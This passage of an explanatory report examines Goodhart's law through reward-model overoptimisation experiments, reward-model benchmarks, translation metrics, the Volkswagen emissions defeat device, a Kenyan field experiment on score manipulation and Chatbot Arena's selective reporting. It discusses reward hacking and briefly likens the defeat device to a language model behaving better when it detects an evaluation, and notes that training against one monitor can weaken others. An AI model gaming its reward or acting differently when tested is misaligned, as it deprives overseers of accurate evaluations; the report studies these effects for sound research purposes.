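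He proposes running a laboratory trial about twice a year to check the written tests, which developers would still use on each new model between trials. The first trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as creating a major biology benchmark, but it also took four people more than a year. Regular trials could eventually show whether models with higher test scores give more help in the laboratory, but at two a year it would take more than eight years to match the 17 trials behind the analysis of chemotherapy after lung surgery. The plan also works only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards after release when a later trial finds a problem. METR acknowledges that they can't do this for a model people have already downloaded.

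## Experiments that optimise the proxy: reward models and translation metrics

Developers train models to pass automated tests. Experiments can measure how much this training also improves the target, which the comparisons in the previous sections cannot do. Researchers raise the proxy by known amounts, measure the target at each stage, and find the point where the target stops rising. This requires many measurements of the target, so it works best where they are cheap. Most of these experiments concern reward models, which predict human ratings and which developers use to train language models.

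### A gold model in place of people

Later work followed the design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at dozens of stages would have cost too much, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores cost almost nothing to obtain, and called it the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels to serve as proxies for the gold model.

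They optimised the proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ responses to the same prompt, and the response with the highest proxy score is selected. The model doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, the model is updated a little at each step so that its responses get higher proxy scores.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the best of 30,000 responses to this one, about a pothole, scored higher on both measures than "A sponge". Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises smoothly to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

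### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the original and the optimised behaviour. For best-of-$n$ sampling it depends only on $n$:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, and the average gold score of the original model set to zero, two simple curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

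The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and differ between the two methods. In both curves, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The second curve has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it is probably wrong for very small amounts of training.

For best-of-$n$ the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which is zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the curve peaks at a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the position of the peak. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The best-of-$n$ curve returns to zero at twice the peak's $d$, and the reinforcement-learning curve at $e$ (about 2.7) times the peak's $d$.

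For best-of-1,000, KL is $6.91 - 0.999 \approx 5.9$ and $d$ is about 2.4. The table shows this calculation for two invented proxies, both with $\alpha = 1$, in standard deviations of the gold score.

| Responses to choose from | KL | $d$ | Gold score, $\beta = 0.25$ | Gold score, $\beta = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
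| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

The first proxy peaks at 147 responses and the second at about 1,400, so best-of-1,000 is slightly too much optimisation for the first and slightly too little for the second. If gold scores are normally distributed, choosing the best of 1,000 by the gold score itself would gain about 3.2 standard deviations. Choosing by either proxy gains well under half of that.

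The best-of-$n$ curve is unusually well supported. Gao and colleagues chose its form from results up to $n = 1{,}000$ before running the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, where the prediction held. They were less successful in modelling the proxy scores, which grow roughly linearly with $d$ but not closely enough for a straight line to fit.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because with a regressional shortfall alone the gold score would still rise, only more slowly than the proxy. For example, longer answers may be better within the proxy's training data, and the proxy then keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

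However, KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning increases the KL from the original model much more for the same change in scores. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies have a smaller $\beta$, which makes the peak higher and places it at a larger KL. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depends on the proxy's size, so size affects the peak almost entirely through $\beta$. Small changes in $\beta$ have large effects. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

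More training data also helps, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were hardly better than guessing. Quadrupling the number of labels improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same labels four times did not.

The size of the language model under optimisation seemed to matter less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold. This comparison covers only two sizes, however. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a later experiment, using training methods without a separate reward model, in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. It also cites work on other tasks in which more capable agents often reached higher proxy rewards and lower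 true rewards. It is therefore unclear whether larger models overoptimise more or less.

Gao and colleagues found no tidy law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that no method can gain more than

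$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons in the training data and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term has a simple origin. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, the data contain no information about any others, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average. A developer who has few comparisons should therefore stop early, and one who collects more can afford a larger $K$, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the data. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by just 25%.

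To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

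A curve in plain $\log M$ did almost as well, though, at 99.0%, and with noisy labels it did slightly better for the smallest proxy. Each fit also uses only ten trained proxies. The experiment is strong evidence that returns to data diminish fast, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. It also didn't involve human raters or training a language model.

The theory sets a ceiling on the gold score but does not predict its fall. The proof that this ceiling is nearly attainable uses a calibrated proxy, meaning that each response's proxy score equals its expected gold score given the data. Optimising a calibrated proxy cannot lower the average gold score. Real reward models lose their calibration on responses unlike those they were trained on, and this causes the gold score to fall.

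### Reward-model accuracy by domain

Running such an experiment for every new reward model would be expensive, so developers usually test the reward model on a fixed set of responses and measure how often it ranks the correct response first. That accuracy is itself a proxy for the quality of the language model that will be trained with the reward model.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test of this kind, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In most domains, the reward model has to find the one correct response among four. Accuracy differs greatly by domain. The top model in the paper's table picked the right response for 96.7% of safety prompts and 77.6% of mathematics prompts, but only 66.3% of prompts with a precise instruction, such as to avoid a certain letter. The ranking of models also differs by domain. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 12 points better than the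 top model at mathematics but 9 points worse on safety.

The researchers first checked the test against best-of-16 sampling, in which 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other tests. A model's average accuracy correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the responses it chose. Accuracy on factual questions was the best single predictor, and accuracy on mathematics predicted results in both mathematics and programming especially well. Accuracy at judging whether a response stays on topic was less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests measures that skill.

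Training gave a very different result. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. They list each reward model's accuracy and the final score of the copy trained with it, which is enough to calculate the correlations.

| Reward models | Number | Accuracy score | Score after training | Correlation within group |
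|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model lineage as the trained model, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | −0.25 |
| As above, but mostly poor because of deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 0.89 |
| Different lineage or different prompts | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 54.5–58.5 | −0.95 |

The correlation over all 17 is 0.72, but it depends entirely on the three bad reward models, which no developer would consider using. Without them it is −0.72. Neither figure is much help in choosing a reward model. In the first group, every reward model did about equally well, so there was little difference to predict. The negative correlation in the last group comes from five cases, and the three with the highest accuracy all had a different lineage from the model they trained, so lineage may explain the correlation.

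The most accurate of the 17 reward models, at 72.9, was also the best at choosing among 16 finished responses. When used for training, however, it raised the score only from 54.1 to 54.5, while a reward model with an accuracy of 55.6 raised it to 60.7. Training produces new kinds of response, and a reward model from a different lineage than the model being trained seems to score these less accurately. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top-scoring reward model's recipe to their own language model rather than use that reward model directly. They found the same contrast between selection and training with other accuracy tests.

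#### Checks against human votes

The previous examples used test scores as targets, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes. The researchers had each of nine reward models pick better and worse responses to 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes. Five of the nine trained models scored above the original, and the other four scored below it by less than the margin of error. The model trained on the choices of the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, scored lowest.

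Frick and colleagues also publish each reward model's accuracy in five domains with checkable answers. The correlations below follow from their rounded figures.

| Domain of the accuracy test | Correlation with the trained model's score from human votes |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.75 |
| General knowledge | 0.49 |
| Programming | 0.41 |
| Following instructions | 0.16 |
| Advanced science | 0.15 |
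| Average of the five | 0.60 |

With only nine models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.94 for mathematics and from about −0.35 to 0.84 for programming. The order of the domains could easily change with another nine models. The votes also covered all sorts of conversation, so the table doesn't establish that accuracy in programming predicts the quality of programs.

Accuracy on ordinary conversations that people had already voted on predicted the outcome better than these five did. A reward model's score in its weakest category also tended to predict the outcome better than its average did. Frick and colleagues suggest that training exploits whatever weakness a reward model has. This is plausible and would be a good reason to validate by category, but they found the pattern after trying many combinations of measures and categories on the same nine models.

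On one set of programming tasks, two of the nine reward models scored the correct program higher less than half the time (44% and 49%). With many reward models, choosing from more candidates eventually made the chosen program less likely to be correct. The reward model with 44% still produced the language model that ranked third in human votes, so it might be a reasonable choice for a general chatbot but not for a coding assistant.

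Accuracy on the first version of RewardBench was negatively correlated with the outcome. However, the researchers had picked popular reward models that scored high on that benchmark, and such a narrow range of scores can easily hide a positive correlation among reward models in general.

#### Safety and agents

Safety is the domain with the least evidence. Most leading reward models choose correctly on 88% to 97% of RewardBench 2's safety prompts, but none of the seven tests that Malik and colleagues used for best-of-16 sampling measures the safety of the chosen responses. The results therefore don't show whether high accuracy on the safety prompts leads to safer models.

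The nearest evidence concerns a different proxy, safety tests taken before training. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares models' scores on seven existing tests with how harmfully the models behaved after reinforcement learning in environments that rewarded an exploit. Most of the tests failed to predict this behaviour. A test of sycophancy, the tendency to adopt the user's opinions, did predict it, but only where the exploit relied on guessing what the user wanted to hear.

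Correlations are far higher in some narrower tests. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), which covers AI agents that work with web pages and images, reports a correlation of 0.981 between reward models' accuracy and success in a guided search on 100 web tasks. But only five reward models were compared, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o, and almost any measure of general ability would rank them correctly. The search also used the reward models for selection, not training.

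### More accurate judges that train worse writers

Reward models usually output a number, but a language model can also act as a reward model by choosing the better of two responses. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested such judges on creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model using votes on Reddit stories, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes. They then trained smaller judges on the gold model's choices. Some of these judges answered immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

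The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the immediate judges did at every size. But when each judge was used to train a writer, the gold model rated the immediate judge's writer higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, which conventionally means winning about two comparisons in three. The interval around the lead excluded zero in five of the eight comparisons. Writers trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with immediate judges.

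The same thing happened between two versions of a single judge. A reasoning judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, yet the 250-step version trained the better writer. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out data are equally robust to optimisation. These results are a reason not to rely on that finding, at least for judges that learned in different ways.

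It is doubtful that people would have preferred the same stories. The gold model is an immediate judge from the same family of models as the other immediate judges, so it may favour the same features. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model compare the best stories, the writers from immediate judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of the stories that the gold model rated highly began with the same line, and readers who saw more than a few of them would have been less impressed. A gold model makes the target easier to measure, but it is still a proxy for readers' judgements, and strong optimisation can exploit its errors as well as those of the smaller judge.

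### Translation metrics

Automatic metrics for machine translation raise the same problem. COMET, for example, is a neural network trained on human ratings. It costs almost nothing to score a translation with it, and the target is the rating a professional translator would give. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares metrics with human ratings in a yearly contest and reports the results separately for each language pair. The separate results matter because developers have many more human ratings to train on in some languages than in others. If a metric agrees closely with human ratings for English to German, that is therefore weak evidence that it will do so for a pair with few ratings.

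These comparisons are also unsafe if the translation systems have used the metric themselves. Some systems now write many candidate translations of each sentence and use a metric to choose among them, which is a form of best-of-$n$ sampling. Suppose a metric and human ratings have a correlation of 0.3 among one system's candidates for a sentence. By the gain rule from the theory section, choosing the candidate with the best metric score out of 100 raises the metric by 2.5 standard deviations and the human rating by 0.75. Now suppose a rival system writes only one translation, which is one standard deviation better on both scales than the first system's average candidate. The rival would score lower on the metric even though human raters would rate it higher.

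Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) compared metric scores with human ratings for systems that use a metric to choose translations. That metric overrated the chosen translations, and so did other neural metrics that were not used to choose them. Metrics trained on similar ratings probably make similar mistakes, so evaluating with a second metric is only a partial safeguard. Similarly, training an AI system against one monitor of its behaviour can make other monitors less effective, even if they were not used in training.

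### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to optimise less. In the first worked example, stopping at 147 responses instead of 1,000 gains 5%. But stopping at 10 would lose 17%, so developers need to measure the target to find roughly the right limit.

In reinforcement learning, the usual way to limit optimisation is a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like early stopping. The language model stopped sooner on the same curve, but its gold score at any given KL was no higher, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Raychev and colleagues varied a similar penalty by a factor of 50, and the weakest setting produced by far the best language model, which peaked at 1,122 Elo points compared with 357 for the strongest. Within the range they tried, too little optimisation did more damage than too much. These scores also came from a gold model, so human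 readers might rate the results of the weakest penalty less highly.

A second remedy is to combine several reward models in an ensemble, in the hope that if one overrates a response, the others will not. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of this. The title of the study by Eisenstein and colleagues states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Averaging can't remove errors that the models share. If every reward model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models lowers the variance to 0.6, and averaging any number of them can't bring it below 0.5. In translation, Kovacs and colleagues found that human raters preferred output chosen using several metrics together to output chosen using one.

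Fresh labels deal with the errors more directly. After some training, people rate the language model's new responses, and the reward model learns from those ratings before training continues. If the coefficients stay the same in every round and the distances $d$ simply add up, the reinforcement-learning curve implies that splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds adds

$$\beta d \log k$$

to the final gold score. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 4$, one round ends at 1.2, two at 2.6 and four at 4.0. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each further round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes these diminishing returns as a result of Gao and colleagues' analysis. They are a projection from the fitted curve, and Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment. They expect the formula to break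 down when the rounds become very short.

Newer methods try to keep the reward model up to date without new ratings. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. It proposes continually adjusting the reward model using the language model's internal activations, which differed in overoptimised responses. This adjustment can detect that the responses have changed, but finding out whether people like the new ones still requires new ratings.

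## When the measured party adapts: vehicle emissions, poverty scores and leaderboards

A training algorithm that optimises a proxy tries out changes and keeps those that raise the score, without knowing what the proxy is for. A company or person who adapts to a proxy usually does know, having read the rule or worked it out. They gain from a good score but have to spend money or effort to get one, so they change most where change takes the least money or effort. Anyone who can estimate how much each change takes can partly predict this adaptation, which is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

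### The cost of a better score

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, use a simple model of these costs. Suppose a lender or aid agency pays people $\beta$ for each unit of some behaviour $x$, such as the number of calls they make. Each person has a natural level $x_0$, and moving away from it costs $\frac{1}{2}c(x - x_0)^2$, so each further unit costs more than the last. A person who wants the largest net gain will move to

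$$x^* = x_0 + \frac{\beta}{c}.$$

Doubling the payment doubles the change, and so does halving the cost.

If everyone has the same $c$, all scores rise by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same and the agency can subtract the rise. If $c$ differs between people, the proxy can become less accurate. Suppose natural behaviour has a standard deviation of 1 in two groups. In group A, where $c$ is low, people raise their scores by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. In group B, $c$ is ten times as high, and people raise their scores by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agency can correct for the difference in average rise if it knows who belongs to which group. But if the changes are unrelated to people's natural behaviour, the correlation between observed and natural behaviour also falls to 0.71 in group A, while in group B it is still 0.995. Subtracting a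 constant cannot restore the correlation, so the same rule can badly weaken a proxy in one category and barely affect it in another.

Manipulation can also improve a proxy. If the people who find it easiest to change their scores are mostly the people the agency is looking for, their effort helps the agency identify them.

The model leaves out people who raise their score by improving the target, as a student does by studying. A similar cost function can cover them. Suppose a company needs to improve its score by a fixed amount. It can do this partly through real improvement, with cost coefficient $c_r$, and partly through changes that affect only the test, with cost coefficient $c_t$. The cheapest combination makes real improvement a share

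$$\frac{c_t}{c_r + c_t}$$

of the total. If $c_t$ is a ninth of $c_r$, only 10% of the improvement in the score is real. In a category where the costs are the other way round, 90% is real, even though the test and the company are the same.

### Laboratory tests and road emissions

Before a new car model goes on sale in Europe, its manufacturer has to show that it emits less than a set amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful air pollutants. Until 2017 this required only a laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. The laboratory result is the proxy, and emissions on the road are the target.

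*Experimental Assessment of NOx Emissions from 73 Euro 6 Diesel Passenger Cars* (2015) reports that most of the cars met the NOx limit of 0.08 grams per kilometre on the official laboratory test. Average emissions for the three main control technologies were between 0.04 and 0.07 grams per kilometre.

Results on the road were very different. The table uses figures from a research organisation, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2014), for diesel cars built to successive European standards.

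| Standard | Year | Limit (g/km) | Road emissions (g/km) | Road emissions divided by limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 3 | 2000 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Euro 4 | 2005 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Euro 5 | 2009 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Euro 6 | 2014 | 0.08 | 0.6 | about 7 |

The emissions limit fell by about 85%, but emissions on the road fell by about 40%. A regulator who looked only at laboratory results would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

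The Euro 6 figure comes from only 15 cars, which ICCT tested with portable equipment. A later ICCT paper on 541 diesel cars reports average road emissions of 4.1 times the limit for Euro 5 and 4.5 times for Euro 6. These averages equal about 0.74 and 0.36 grams per kilometre, so road emissions fell by about half between the two standards, nearly as much as the limit did. Road emissions were far above the limit in both samples, but the larger sample gives little support to the idea that the gap widened sharply with Euro 6.

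Green Car Reports' *Are clean diesels actually not nearly as clean as claimed* quotes ICCT's finding that the excess came from everyday events, such as going up a slight incline, and from the exhaust system's routine self-cleaning, rather than from unusual driving. The excess was also technically avoidable. In ICCT's *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (2014), a few of the 15 cars did much better than the others. The 541 cars included some Euro 6 models below the limit and others at 12 times the limit.

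#### Petrol cars, diesel cars and trucks

Road tests have generally found petrol cars near or below their nitrogen oxide limits. ICCT's road tests covered only diesel cars, so they provide no petrol ratio to compare with the 4.5. This difference from diesel fits the cost argument. A petrol engine normally burns its fuel with just enough air for a standard catalytic converter to remove most of the nitrogen oxides, on the road as well as in the laboratory. Diesel exhaust contains too much oxygen for that converter to remove them, so lowering emissions on the road costs more. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers who measured the Volkswagens described below, says diesel manufacturers had to balance emissions against running costs, the cost of the engine and warranty claims. Adjusting the controls to suit the laboratory test avoided much of this expense.

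Diesel trucks are a useful comparison with diesel cars because they use the same fuel. According to the International Transport Forum (ITF), the newest trucks typically emit less on the road than their limits allow, and an average 30-tonne truck emits less nitrogen oxide than an average modern diesel car. Just Auto's *Cars emit more NOx than trucks and buses* describes an ICCT analysis of 24 trucks and buses that attributes the difference largely to regulation. European rules already required checks of trucks on the road, which made it much harder to pass with changes that work only in the laboratory. Trucks also have more room for exhaust equipment and cost far more than cars, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of regulation.

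#### The Volkswagen case

The best-known adaptation came to light through a small US study. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested three diesel vehicles for ICCT, using portable equipment on set routes in California. They also took one vehicle on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Two of the three were Volkswagens. One emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the US standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

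In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected the laboratory emissions test and ran the full emissions controls only during it. A language model might similarly behave better when it detects an evaluation. The cars had passed the laboratory test for approval, and repeating it more carefully would not have exposed the software, because they would have passed again.

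The road study was cheap, with an award of about $69,000, roughly a third of the budget proposed, according to slides by Carder and colleagues (2016). Nobody had designed it to look for fraud, and Thiruvengadam attributes much of its result to luck. It shows how field evidence can reveal a response that regulators had not anticipated, whereas a laboratory experiment on adaptation usually allows only the responses its designers thought of.

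It is harder to say how much of the wider gap came from illegal software. ICCT's *Reassessment of Excess NOx from European Diesel Cars* classes emissions as "extreme" above a threshold that, for most tests, is three or four times the limit. About 42% of 1,400 official tests under controlled conditions exceeded it. ICCT infers that cars with results this high almost certainly contain a prohibited device, but exhaust measurements alone cannot distinguish prohibited software from poor engineering or a legal exemption.

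#### Testing on the road

In September 2017 a road test with portable equipment became part of European approval. Its first phase allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit, according to an earlier ICCT paper, or about 0.17 grams per kilometre for a Euro 6 diesel. The average Euro 6 car among the 541 emitted more than twice that amount. Diesel cars approved under the new test have generally been much cleaner in use, but it is unclear how much of this is due to the test, because technology was also improving and no comparable group of new cars was exempt.

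The road test is still a proxy, because a manufacturer knows roughly which speeds, temperatures and hills it can include. But it narrows the gap between test results and emissions in everyday driving, because it makes it harder to lower emissions only during the test. Software that cleans the exhaust under most road conditions also cleans it for most drivers.

### An experiment with phone data in Kenya

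Governments in poor countries often decide who should receive aid using a poverty score based on visible signs, such as a household's possessions, because they cannot observe income. People adapt to these scores, and *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the Kenya paper, cites two examples. In Indonesia, a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. In Colombia, after local officials learned the eligibility formula, manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

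Private lenders in Kenya use a related method, scoring applicants by how they use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula, then took $30,000 in a day. Such cases have real stakes, but we cannot tell from them how the same people would have behaved under a different rule. To learn this, Björkegren and colleagues ran a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi.

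#### Measuring the cost of manipulation

The participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones but not what they said or wrote. In some weeks they received a flat payment, so the researchers could measure their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app offered each person a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. A few offers were negative, so people lost money for each call or text.

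Dividing the payment per unit by the average change gives the cost coefficient $c$. Paying one cent per text message raised the number of texts by about 24.5 a week, which implies a $c$ of about 0.04. Paying one cent per person called during working hours added only 0.5 people. The estimate of 24.5 texts is very imprecise, with a standard error of 16, but a joint test gives strong evidence that people responded to the payments.

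Some responses were indirect. When the app paid people for missed incoming calls, they also sent more texts, presumably to ask their friends to call. The researchers could have included such side effects in the model, but most of their estimates were too imprecise, so they set all the side effects to zero.

Some people also found manipulation easier than others. Those who described themselves as good with technology found it 9% easier on average than those who did not, but the person at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate found it about twice as easy as the person at the 10th. Most of the variation was therefore within the two groups, and the designers could not have corrected it with a separate constant for each group.

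#### Building a rule that allows for manipulation

An ordinary prediction rule chooses weights that fit people's natural behaviour. The robust rule chooses them to fit the behaviour that the weights themselves will cause. With $y$ for the payment a person should receive, it minimises the average over all people of

$$\left[y - \alpha - \sum_k \beta_k\left(x_{0k} + \frac{\beta_k}{c_k}\right)\right]^2,$$

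where $\alpha$ is a constant, $k$ runs over the behaviours, and the costs $c_k$ also differ between people. A large weight on a cheap behaviour now brings in a lot of noise, because some people will change it far more than others.

The table shows the two rules for identifying high earners. The weights, in cents per call or text, are those the participants faced. The costs come from the final analysis.

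| Behaviour | Cost coefficient | Weight in ordinary rule | Weight in robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.48 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule keeps almost the same weight on calls, which are expensive to manipulate, but cuts the weight on texts sent by 73%. The usual methods of simplifying a model would not make this change, because they account only for how well each behaviour predicts income before anyone has a reason to manipulate it.

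#### Results

In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that they were high earners, or that they had some other trait. The researchers randomly assigned the rule the app used, and whether participants saw its formula or only its aim. Those who saw only the aim often guessed the formula wrongly. Across the rules, 38.5% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when the formula was secret and 75.4% when it was public, although most of the estimates were not statistically significant.

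The 2020 version gives the typical gap between the payment people received and the one they should have received, averaged over income, intelligence and phone activity.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Formula public | $4.93 | $4.31 |

With the formula public, the robust rule's error was 13% lower than the ordinary rule's. The 2025 version reports that disclosure made the ordinary rule 23% worse and the robust rule 9.3% worse, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. The 2020 version's equivalent of the 9.3% figure is 8%, but it compares the public robust rule with the secret ordinary one ($4.31 against $4.00). Compared with its own secret version, the robust rule got 13% worse. Disclosure still harmed the robust rule less than the ordinary one, but the difference was smaller than in the headline figures.

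Random assignment makes this much cleaner evidence than the emissions data. The experiment still tests adaptation, not how well phone data measure poverty. The data were nearly useless for that, since phone behaviour explained about 3% of the variation in income. The errors in the table are larger than the average payment of about $3. The researchers also used preliminary cost estimates and, until January 2020, a faulty calculation of how costs vary between people. They estimate that the typical rule they used still had 90% of the advantage of a corrected one. The stakes were also small, and participants faced a new offer every week. A borrower with months to experiment and a larger loan to gain would probably find easier ways to change the score.

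#### Retraining and cheaper estimates

Lenders more often keep the formula secret and retrain it as people's behaviour changes. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case where this approach fails. An ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining moved the weight to other behaviours, which people then manipulated, and the error was about 1,500. The next retraining moved the weight back to the original behaviour, which looked informative again because nobody had been manipulating it, and the error returned to about 4,200. The robust rule had an error of about 7. The researchers chose this case to show how badly retraining can go, and in other cases it settles down, but it shows why a good fit to recent data is weak evidence that a rule will work after its release.

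Few organisations could run a similar experiment to measure costs. In a 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues tried a survey with hypothetical questions instead. Survey estimates of the costs of seven behaviours ranged from 3.8 to 5.9, whereas the experimental estimates differed a hundredfold, from 0.035 to 3.5. The model still predicts that a rule for income based on the survey would achieve about four fifths of the improvement available from the experimental costs, but it predicts no improvement for intelligence. Nobody tested the survey-based rules on people, so these predictions depend on the model being right.

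### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by public votes between anonymous models. Companies have a strong incentive to rank well because the ranking affects press coverage and sales, and they can try out many versions of a model at little cost. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

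Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody changes a model to please the voters. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues recommend limiting the number of versions, for example to three at a time, which would reduce the excess to about 8 points. They also want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently. Collecting new votes after the release would remove the error if the operators discarded the earlier votes.

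Fresh votes would not help if the versions really differ in how much they appeal to voters, because a company can then pick the one that suits the Arena best, which may not be the best for its customers. Singh and colleagues also point out that the version on the leaderboard is not guaranteed to be the one the public can use. Meta's entry for Llama 4 was an experimental version tuned for conversation, different from the model that people could download.

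The Arena's operators replied that every developer could test models before release, and that a company that submits fewer models has not been treated unfairly. This addresses the complaint about access, but not the statistical bias from publishing only the best score. If every company tested 27 models and published only the best score, all the published scores would be too high, especially for companies whose models varied more.

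Companies also receive data from the comparisons, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is good evidence that the data helps with prompts of that kind, but weaker evidence of overfitting, because a model that had become more useful to Arena visitors would also improve. Separating the two would require a test on quite different prompts.

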